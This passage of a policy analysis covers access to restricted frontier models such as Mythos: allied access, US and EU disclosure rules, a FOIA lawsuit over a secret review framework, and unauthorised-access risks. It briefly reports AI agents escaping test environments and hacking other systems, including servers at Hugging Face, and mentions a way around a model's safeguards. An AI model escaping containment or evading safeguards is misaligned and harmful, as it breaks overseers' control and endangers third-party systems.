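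The practical harm was probably modest for an organisation that had received Mythos 5 only three days earlier, but the political effect was larger. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed allies that the United States could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive and nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

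Foreign access recovered unevenly after the export controls ended. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 within four weeks, by 25 July. But in September Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, although no export order was in force. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into an access programme that includes Mythos 5.1, which gave foreign members a route to the model but did not guarantee access.

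A foreign customer can do even less about an informal restriction than about an export order. The June directive was a legal act, and an American company sued to overturn it. In September, UK AISI had no order to challenge, only a request from officials, which the developers were free to refuse, and a decision by Anthropic.

### Does the US framework limit sharing with other governments?

In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the unpublished August framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The executive order behind the framework does not settle this. If UK AISI is one of the order's "other trusted partners", it would have to wait until the US government had had a model for 30 days, and the September request would simply be an application of the framework. But a developer could argue that giving a model to a tester is not a release. In that case,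 UK AISI could work alongside the US government, as it did in 2024, when the two countries' institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The October reversal suggests that any rule against sharing has exceptions, at least for Britain. It does not show whether the framework contains such a rule, because officials may have made the September request separately from the framework. This question matters most to governments that, unlike Britain, have no established testing arrangement to restore. A developer that has read the framework may be unable to tell them why it is refusing them access.

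### The European Union's powers

The EU is the only recipient discussed here that can demand access by law. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

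RUSI contrasts the EU's rules, which a company can read before it decides to sell there, with the American order, which allows early access on the basis of a classified threshold. RUSI also says developers are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. This is understandable, since what a developer shows the AI Office may lead to a fine rather than the advice it might get from UK AISI.

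The Commission's powers under the Act only partly fit restricted models. They are for checking whether a provider is complying with the Act and for investigating serious risks, so they would not entitle the Commission to scan its own networks with Mythos. They also apply to models on the EU market, and a developer that gave a model only to American organisations could argue that it had not put the model there. That argument would be weaker for Mythos 5.2, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is sold publicly.

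The Act also leaves national security to the member states. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. If a European intelligence service used Mythos to find flaws in a foreign network, the Act would not govern that use or require the service to disclose it. The developer's general-purpose model would still be subject to the Act if it were also sold for ordinary work. The Commission could therefore examine the model without learning how the intelligence service had used it.

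On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### What allies lose by waiting

Allied governments run much of the same software as the US government. If a US agency gets a model first and reports the flaws it finds, the software makers' patches will also protect allies that install them promptly. A short American head start could then do those allies very little harm. But attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so an ally that is slow to update could be worse off than before the patch was released.

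Allies without access to a model lose more in two situations. The first is when they use custom software, such as a tax system built for one ministry, which no American agency is likely to scan for them. The second is when a US intelligence agency finds a flaw it might want to use and keeps it secret. An allied government with the same software would remain exposed to anyone else who found the flaw, and perhaps to the American agency itself. The ally could look for the flaw only if it had a comparable model.

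Allies have little time to prepare before attackers catch up. In July, UK AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers catch up at that pace, an ally that waits 30 days for access loses between a seventh and a quarter of its preparation time. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend, so its lead may have lasted longer.

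An ally could rely on open models instead. Washington can't switch off a model that runs on the ally's own machines, but the ally would have to accept being months behind the frontier. RUSI expects American restrictions to push some countries this way, often towards Chinese models, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Other countries will try to build their own models. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, but RUSI doubts that such projects can deliver full independence.

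### Would wider allied access cause more leaks?

Every new recipient adds some risk, whatever its nationality. Excluding allies makes sense on these grounds only if they add more risk than American organisations would, or if a leak from them would do more damage.

The US government cannot vet an allied foreign ministry's staff, inspect its networks or prosecute a leaker there without the ally's help. A foreign intelligence service could also keep flaws the model finds in American software for its own use, which would divert the findings even if nothing leaked.

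The record from 2026 gives little support to a general rule against giving allies access. The unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview in April, about two months before Anthropic's international expansion. When the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 in June, it cleared the foreign employees of listed American companies, so it evidently did not consider foreign nationality enough reason to exclude someone. The official who explained the September request spoke of securing American systems first and is not reported to have mentioned leaks.

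UK AISI's July incident is better evidence for caution, because it shows that a skilled and friendly government body can lose control of what a restricted model does. But the model did not leak, and the institute noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported their own incidents. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the institute had done extensive work on its security and monitoring by October.

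The type of access probably matters more than the recipient's country. Glasswing partners do not hold Mythos's weights, so a thief who broke into a partner's systems could not take the model. The thief could steal an account, which Anthropic can close, or a list of unrepaired flaws, which nobody can take back. A developer can reduce that danger by requiring good security of every recipient, as Anthropic said it did in June. An American company with poor security would be a worse choice than a careful foreign ministry.

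## What has to be disclosed about recipients, and to whom?

No known US or EU rule requires a developer or an agency to publish who has a restricted model. Some broader rules come close by requiring agencies to list their uses of AI, record their purchases or brief Congress, and by requiring developers to describe their models. How much these rules would reveal depends heavily on the agency. CISA, a civilian agency, has to report a good deal about its use of AI, but most of the public reporting rules exempt the NSA, which belongs to both the military and the intelligence community.

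### Federal AI use inventories

Civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The current rules are in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. The lists had to include trials and tools still in development, whether the agency had built the AI or bought it.

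The NSA's use of Mythos would not appear in an inventory. The inventory requirement applies to each agency "except for the Department of Defense and elements of the Intelligence Community", and the NSA is in both groups. Cyber Command is also exempt because it is part of the Defense Department. Civilian departments may leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Broadly, that means a system that is used for intelligence or military command, or that handles classified information. The Energy Department could therefore run a withheld model on a classified network without listing it.

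CISA's reported use of Mythos seems to need an entry in the inventory that the Department of Homeland Security has to file, because CISA is part of the department and scanning civilian agencies' code for flaws is not intelligence work. But OMB lets agencies report some common uses of commercial AI collectively, including "Managing or implementing security controls for information systems". A department that took this option would certify only that it uses AI for cybersecurity. OMB created the option because so much ordinary office software now includes AI, and a model that most companies cannot buy hardly fits that description. Still, the department initially decides which category applies.

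An individual entry would reveal more, but probably not the model. The form has fields for the vendor's name, the problem the AI should solve and the date the agency began using it, but none for the model. An entry that listed Anthropic and described a search for software flaws could refer equally well to Mythos or a public Claude model. An agency can also keep an entry off the public list if the Freedom of Information Act would let it withhold the information. It must still publish whatever details it can, and it may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment.

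The latest inventory cannot answer the question, because agencies completed it months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It listed 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive (2026). The next one could be more informative, particularly about NASA, a civilian agency that was deploying Mythos according to press reports cited by Judge Lin. However, these lists also depend on how each agency interprets the reporting rules. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting rather than any major change in use. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had earlier told 15 agencies to add required information missing from their inventories.

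CAISI's testing might not appear either. The guidance exempts basic and applied research, and CAISI could argue that measuring a model is research.

Security agencies have some rules of their own, including a national security memorandum on AI that President Trump signed on 6 June. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the memorandum as containing safeguards against overreliance on AI. If the memorandum requires an inventory, the list would probably stay inside the government.

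The National Archives has also told agencies how to decide which AI materials count as federal records. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers inputs, outputs and audit trails. Having to keep such records does not oblige an agency to publish them, but they could be very useful to an inspector general who later wanted to know what an agency had asked a model to do.

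### Public contract records

Agencies report most of their unclassified purchases to public databases, which generally show the buyer, the seller, the price and a short description. Such a record could show that an agency pays Anthropic, but it would show that the purchase included a withheld model only if the contracting officer happened to name the model in the description.

Several known routes would leave no such record. The NSA's red teams reportedly got Mythos through Project Glasswing, which offered its partners free usage, so there may have been no purchase to report. CAISI's testing agreements are not purchases of a service. An agency that reached a model through its existing cloud account would appear as a customer of the cloud company. Classified contracts do not appear in the public databases.

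OMB's separate memo on buying AI adds little here because it exempts AI bought as part of a national security system, as the law firm Hunton notes in its summary.

The Pentagon sometimes chooses to disclose more. In May it announced its agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. But a list of suppliers does not show whether any of them provides a withheld model.

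### Reporting to the intelligence committees

The National Security Act requires the president and the heads of intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Someone outside the executive branch is more likely to learn that the NSA has a withheld model through this requirement than through any other standing duty.

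An agency's duty to report its activities might not always reveal its access to a model, because the duty doesn't extend to the tools it uses. If the NSA used Mythos to break into a foreign ministry, it might have to report the operation but not the model. The agency is also the first to judge whether getting access to a new model is important enough to report, and it has some room to limit details that would expose sensitive sources and methods. A separate law requires the Defense Department to notify the armed services committees promptly of sensitive military cyber operations, but that duty also covers operations rather than tools.

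CISA's scanning of civilian networks is not an intelligence activity, so this duty would not cover it. The committees that oversee CISA can ask about it only if they already know enough to raise the question.

The NSA's director told Senator Warner about the agency's Mythos test, so the information does sometimes reach Congress. It is not clear whether the director was fulfilling the legal duty or just talking to a senator. The public learned of the conversation only because Warner described it in June.

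Committee members usually cannot publish what an agency tells them in secret. In 2021, for example, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA, asking them to speed up the declassification of a privacy board's study of the CIA. The CIA later released the senators' letter with parts blacked out, according to a Department of Justice (2025) summary of a court case. A senator who learned that an agency was misusing a withheld model could also be unable to tell the public.

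### California, New York and the EU code

The state laws and the EU code apply to developers, not agencies. The answers here about what they would reveal are less certain than those about the inventories, because they are based on how the rules were generally understood at adoption. Later amendments or guidance may have changed the details.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and their assessment of catastrophic risks. Making a model available to an outside party for use counts as deployment, but giving it to someone mainly for evaluation does not. Anthropic giving Mythos 5 to selected organisations would therefore seem to count. Anthropic would have to disclose that the model existed and had restrictions, but the law does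 not require developers to name their customers. Developers can also remove details for national security reasons.

New York's RAISE Act would not reveal a recipient either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to bring it closer to the California law, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state. If an agency lost control of a withheld model, the report might describe what happened, but the law does not generally require developers to identify who was using the model.

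Developers sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI because following it helps them show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models before putting it on the EU market. They also document how they distribute their models, but a description such as "through an interface, to approved customers" would be enough. The AI Office has to keep most of this information confidential. A European official could therefore learn a lot about Mythos 5.2 without finding out whether the NSA, or a European intelligence service, was using it.

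### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers have told the public much more about their restricted models than about who uses them. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that accompanied its announcement, describes dangerous capabilities in detail. It says that government organisations helped to test for these capabilities but does not name the organisations.

Anthropic named its eleven outside launch partners for Project Glasswing, but in its announcements and programme pages it has since described most recipients only by rough totals, industries or general labels. OpenAI publishes the conditions for joining Daybreak. It has a separate application form for governments, which shows only that they can apply.

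Even if a company named an agency, readers could not understand the agency's access without knowing which version of the model it had, whether it was testing the model or using it, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model ran on a classified network. Anthropic and OpenAI have not routinely published these details for any US agency.

The gap probably has a commercial explanation. An AI developer would normally ask for a partner's consent before naming it. Apple and Microsoft could benefit from being listed as defenders, but an intelligence agency has little reason to agree. Britain's AI Security Institute is the main exception among government recipients, and most of what the public knows about its access comes from the institute's own publications.

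### *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The agency has to search for existing records but does not have to create a list of recipients. A lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government, is the main test so far of whether FOIA can be used to identify the recipients of restricted models.

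On 7 August, Protect Democracy wrote to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the text of the August framework for reviewing models, the companies taking part in it and its legal basis. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy did not request documents naming the trusted partners until September.

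The group asked the agencies for faster handling. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer the request for faster handling within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked the group to resend the request by another method.

Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because officials may apply the framework to each new model and choose new partners each time. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the liability protections for companies that share cybersecurity information without having seen the terms of GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE depends on those protections, and a senior official had said that the effort would be "fundamentally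 challenged" without renewal.

The complaint also compares the government's secrecy with what followed an accident at OpenAI in July, when models in an internal test escaped and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour. This is fair evidence that a company can disclose a serious security failure quickly, but describing a past failure is different from publishing a list of organisations that attackers might target.

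Protect Democracy told the court it did not want classified information, including the secret benchmarks for covered models. It filed a motion for an injunction with its complaint, and in its proposed order it asked for the records by 30 September, with an index of anything the agencies withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists several supporting declarations, including one from California state senator Josh Becker.

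The two sides then reached an agreement. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE gave to AI companies, documents identifying the framework's trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The most detailed public account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted on its website.

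### The exemptions and the index

ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency is withholding and identifies the exemption the agency relies on. The requester can use the index to challenge the decision without having seen the records, and a judge can use it to decide which ones to examine in private. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington.

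ONCD relied on four exemptions:

- Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. ONCD applied it to the framework and to the documents about trusted partners, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- Exemption 3 protects information that another law requires or allows an agency to keep secret. ONCD cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the same law that protects companies in GOLD EAGLE, for both the framework and the partner documents.
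- Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outsiders. ONCD used it for the partner documents, because officials had derived the partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.
- Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and communications with the president. ONCD used it for the framework and for a draft executive order.

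The case for secrecy is strongest for the draft order. It is dated 24 May, nine days before President Trump signed the final version, and officials discussed legal authority in it. It is also the only record ONCD offered on the legal basis for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the court lets ONCD withhold it, the public may have to wait for another lawsuit to learn that basis.

The argument for withholding the framework is weaker. The seven-page document is dated 31 July, and the White House described the framework as complete three days later. It is hard to see how a finished document that officials then reviewed with companies could count as part of an internal discussion, though ONCD may be relying on the separate protection for presidential communications. The claim that the framework is classified also conflicts with a White House official's remark to reporters in August, quoted in Protect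 Democracy's complaint, which implied that the framework was unclassified but that the government did not intend to share it widely. The official may have been mistaken, or officials may have classified the document later, which the rules permit in some circumstances. If only part of it is secret, ONCD would normally have to release the rest, but ONCD maintained that it could not separate out anything for release.

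Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, replied in the same article that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests but had "no good reason to hide how the program works". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they did not know what the scheme involved.

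Whether the partner documents can be withheld is a closer question. Companies usually keep their customer lists private, so Exemption 4 probably covers at least some of the names. The argument for withholding is weaker for partners that a developer has already announced. Exemption 4 also may not cover officials' approval of a particular customer, because that is the government's own decision rather than information it received from a company. The agency could answer that releasing the approval would reveal the customer's name.

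Exemption 3 looks harder to justify. Congress passed the 2015 law to encourage companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. A list of customers does not obviously fit either category, and a government rulebook fits even less well.

### What the index revealed anyway

ONCD released no records, but its index contains the best documentary evidence so far of how the government clears partners. In Bot Mutiny's paraphrase, the index describes 28 records, totalling 46 pages, as messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". Twenty-seven were emails, and the other was a letter from the Commerce Department, possibly the one that restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations in June.

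These messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so, and they continued after both of the June restrictions had ended. The messages are stronger evidence that the government regularly cleared customers than the anonymous press reports from the summer. They also suggest that developers submitted their customer lists and officials told them which customers they had cleared.

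The index doesn't give the number of partners, and nobody can work it out from the number of emails, because one email might name a hundred organisations and several might concern a single model. It is also unclear whether any of the partners is a government agency. The executive order treats the government as a separate recipient, with access before the "other trusted partners", so these messages might not mention the NSA. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public could get a long list of companies without learning which agencies use the models.

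Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November, and no later one is known. The court could order ONCD to release some of the records, ask for a better explanation or accept the exemptions.

### Could someone simply ask the NSA?

A request sent directly to the NSA would probably fare worse. The agency's own secrecy statute lets it withhold almost anything about its activities. It can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, in which case the requester would not even get an index.

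After Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had broken into its systems, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2012, accepting that even acknowledging such a relationship could reveal something about the NSA's work. The case is a close precedent, and the NSA could make much the same argument about a relationship with Anthropic, although Senator Warner's remarks and the press reports have made that relationship less secret.

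Less secretive agencies are also slow to answer requests. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by Adam Marshall of the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the government's backlog of FOIA requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Anthropic released three new versions of Mythos after April 2026, so an answer that took that long would often describe a model the agency had already replaced.

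Journalists have begun to test the law on military uses of AI. In September, Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation. The suit concerns senior military officials' use of generative AI tools, which are not necessarily restricted models, but it could show how willing the Pentagon is to release records about AI use.

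### Senator Budd's letter about CAISI

CAISI's published evaluations were one of the few ways the public could learn that a government body had examined a particular model and what it had found, though they were never a list of recipients. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, which gave Congress reason to be concerned about losing that source.

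Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the national security agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He sent copies to the NSA's director, the White House chief of staff and three cabinet secretaries.

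Budd supported the NSA's role in testing models, arguing that published findings help researchers and companies outside the government. He cited CAISI, which had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That example supports publishing tests of foreign models more clearly than publishing tests of withheld American ones. A report on DeepSeek's weaknesses helps its users avoid them, whereas a detailed report on how Mythos attacks a network might help an attacker.

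The letter made a request but set no deadline and listed no questions. Budd did not ask which agencies had access to restricted models, and a favourable reply might not have told him. It is unclear whether Cairncross or Kratsios answered. CAISI's later assessment of the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 does not show whether CAISI may again publish its findings on models that American developers are withholding.

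Agencies often answer courteous letters from individual members of Congress, but a single member, unlike a committee with a subpoena, has no practical way to compel an answer. Protect Democracy obtained an index within two months of filing its lawsuit, which is more than any congressional letter on this subject is known to have produced.

### Models whose existence is not public

All these rules are easier to use when the public knows a model exists. In November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe,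 and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The staff accounts are anonymous and describe a debate rather than a decision. But if a developer did keep a model internal, outsiders would learn very little about it under the existing rules, and only slightly more if the developer then gave it to one agency.

| Rule | Who gets the information | If an agency uses a withheld model | If only the developer uses the model |
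|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI inventories | OMB and the public | Nothing for the NSA; perhaps the vendor for a civilian agency | Nothing |
| Contract records | The public | Perhaps the seller; nothing for free or classified access | Nothing |
| Intelligence committee reporting | The committees, usually in secret | Possibly the agency and the model | Nothing |
| SB 53 | The public, and a California state office in confidence | The model's existence, but not the recipient | Summaries of risk, in confidence |
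| RAISE Act, due in 2027 | The public and New York State | Probably the model's existence, but not the recipient | Probably very little in public |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the AI Office, in confidence | The model if it is on the EU market, but not the recipient | Probably nothing |
| FOIA | Whoever asks | Depends on the exemptions; nothing released so far in the main case | Only what officials have written about it |

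SB 53 is the only rule here that clearly addresses models a developer keeps to itself. It requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The summaries are confidential, so a state official might know about a dangerous model that the public has never heard of.

The federal order gives even less assurance. Its framework is voluntary, and its 30-day window comes before a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer that planned no release would have no obvious date for the window to start. The developer could still invite the NSA to examine the model, and nobody would have to announce the examination. VandeHei's December report indicates that the agency does look at unreleased models.

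If the NSA only evaluated an internal model, the developer would probably not have deployed it under California's SB 53 and would not have to publish a report. If the agency then used the model for its own work, the developer might have to disclose that the model existed, but not who was using it. Testing could become use simply because an analyst kept the same account open after the test ended, and California would rely on the developer to notice the change and decide that the law applied.

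## How does an undisclosed list affect the risk of theft and unauthorised use?

Developers and agencies keep recipients' names secret partly for security. Someone who wants to use Mythos without permission will find it harder to steal an account if they don't know who has one. But people can steal a restricted model or gain unauthorised access to it in several ways, and keeping the names secret hinders some of these methods much more than others.

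### How a model can escape

The most serious loss would be the model's weights, because the developer could never take them back. Glasswing partners do not hold the weights, so a thief would have to break into Anthropic or one of the cloud companies that offer the model, whose names Anthropic has published. Knowing a recipient's name would help a thief steal the weights only if the recipient had its own copy, as an agency might after a classified deployment. Even then, the name might not help much, since foreign intelligence services were presumably trying to get into the NSA's networks long before Mythos existed.

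Outsiders can also use someone else's account, with a password they stole or one an employee shared. Whether recipients are named matters much more for this risk, because an attacker who learns that a certain hospital group has Mythos can look up its security staff and try to trick one of them into giving up a login. The developer can limit the damage by closing the account, but only after someone notices the intruder.

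Contractors have access too. Developers hire outside firms to help build and test their models, and these firms would not appear on a list of recipients. Recipients have their own contractors, whom an attacker could sometimes identify from the recipient's name.

An undisclosed list does not stop a dishonest insider, who already knows that their employer has the model. It could still hinder a foreign intelligence service that wants to bribe an insider but does not know which organisations have the model.

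Finally, the model's answers can leak. The most dangerous ones are reports of unrepaired flaws, and a thief who knows a recipient's name knows where to look for them. If a software company is known to be searching its own products with Mythos, its internal bug reports become more valuable to steal. A rival developer could also copy the model by training its own on a large collection of Mythos's answers, a method known as distillation. The rival would need far more answers than a thief looking for one useful flaw, so Mythos's developer would be more likely to notice.

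### The April 2026 access to Mythos Preview

In the best-documented case, an online group began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly got in through a contractor's access.

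Its members could send requests to the model and read the answers. None of the reports says they copied the weights. Bloomberg's source also claimed that they could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the breach considerably worse, but no one has publicly confirmed the claim.

The source said the group had used Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so the access lasted at least 14 days. It is unclear when it ended.

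Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor. It said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This wording suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg rather than from its own monitoring.

CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company uses a small number of vendors to develop its models. The contractor was apparently one of these and not a Glasswing recipient. Publishing the names of all of the roughly 40 recipients in April, instead of only 12, would not have given the group any information it needed or alerted anyone else to watch this contractor. The case is good evidence that restricted access can fail within hours, but it is little help in deciding whether to keep recipients'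 names secret.

It is also unclear how the investigation ended or what Anthropic changed because of it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which monitor automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. Nothing public connects that product to the April breach. A monitor that looked only for hacking attempts might have missed this group, because its requests were reportedly harmless. To catch it, Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorised people were using the account.

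David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, and that each addition made a leak more likely. He also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that a government used the weakness the amateurs found, although one could have.

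Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to get hold of the model. If he is right, the announcement attracted intruders regardless of who the recipients were.

### The dispute over a firm with suspected ties to China

A different kind of problem in June involved an organisation that reportedly had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos. Many later accounts go beyond the original reports.

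Albergotti (2026) first reported the story on 13 June in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published by the news site Semafor. One anonymous source said the White House had imposed the June export controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it had got access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the controls. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, publicly defended the decision that day and attributed it to the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

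A day later, Fortune (2026) cited Semafor as reporting that a Chinese-linked group was suspected of having already used the technique Amazon found for getting around those safeguards. Albergotti's article described the suspected access and the technique, but did not say the group had used the technique.

The Washington Post published a more detailed account on 15 June, based on anonymous officials. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which summarises it, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic had provided. Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had access, but took several days to name them. Officials began to consider export controls, then found that the additional list included a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company lost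 its access as soon as the problem was discovered.

The two lists total about 160 organisations, close to the roughly 150 that Anthropic announced on 2 June, so they probably describe the same expansion. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concluded that the Korean company was the group in Semafor's story. That seems likely, but Albergotti had not named an organisation. Gizmodo also noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that a warning from Amazon's chief executive had reportedly triggered the controls. These connections are a reason to want a second source for the Post's account, but they are not evidence that it is wrong.

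Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported that South Korea's three big telecommunications operators all denied involvement. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos. KT said an internal review had found no such problem. SK Telecom, which had joined Glasswing earlier that month and had access, said that nobody had confirmed the anonymous claims and that there was no basis for linking it to China. The officials did not name a company, so SK Telecom's membership does not show that it was the one they meant.

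Later versions introduced further errors. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) refers to "China-linked entities", although the other summaries of the Post's report describe a single company. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the Korean company had "unauthorized access", but according to the Post's sources, Anthropic had granted the access and withdrew it after officials objected.

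The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic also does not establish that anybody in China had used Mythos. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the letter warned about foreign military intelligence, but the warning concerned what might happen.

Anonymous officials said that Anthropic had admitted a Korean company they suspected of ties to China, and that it had been slow to give them the names. The published accounts do not include details of the suspected ties, which could have been anything from ordinary business with a Chinese supplier to work for Chinese intelligence. The accounts also do not describe any theft, misuse or transfer of the model to China.

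If the officials' story is accurate, it shows one advantage of disclosing names, at least in confidence. Monitoring for stolen accounts would not have found this company, because it was using its own account. Officials could object to the company only after they had the list. They may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, or a stricter view of what counts as a tie to China. Anthropic could have given them the names sooner without publishing any.

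### An illustration of how risk grows with the list

Lindner's point that more recipients make a leak more likely can be expressed as a formula. Suppose each recipient has the same chance *p* of a compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* recipients avoid a compromise that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

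The table uses invented values of *p*. The list sizes roughly match the named recipients in April, all recipients in April, the organisations added in June, and the total of about 200 that Bloomberg reported afterwards.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one compromise a year, if *p* is 1% | If *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 1% |
| 40 | 33% | 4% |
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

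If each of 200 recipients had a 1% chance of being compromised within a year, at least one probably would be, but at 0.1% each, probably none would. A developer that reduced each recipient's risk from 1% to 0.1% could therefore give access to 200 recipients and still run a lower overall risk than with 40 at 1%.

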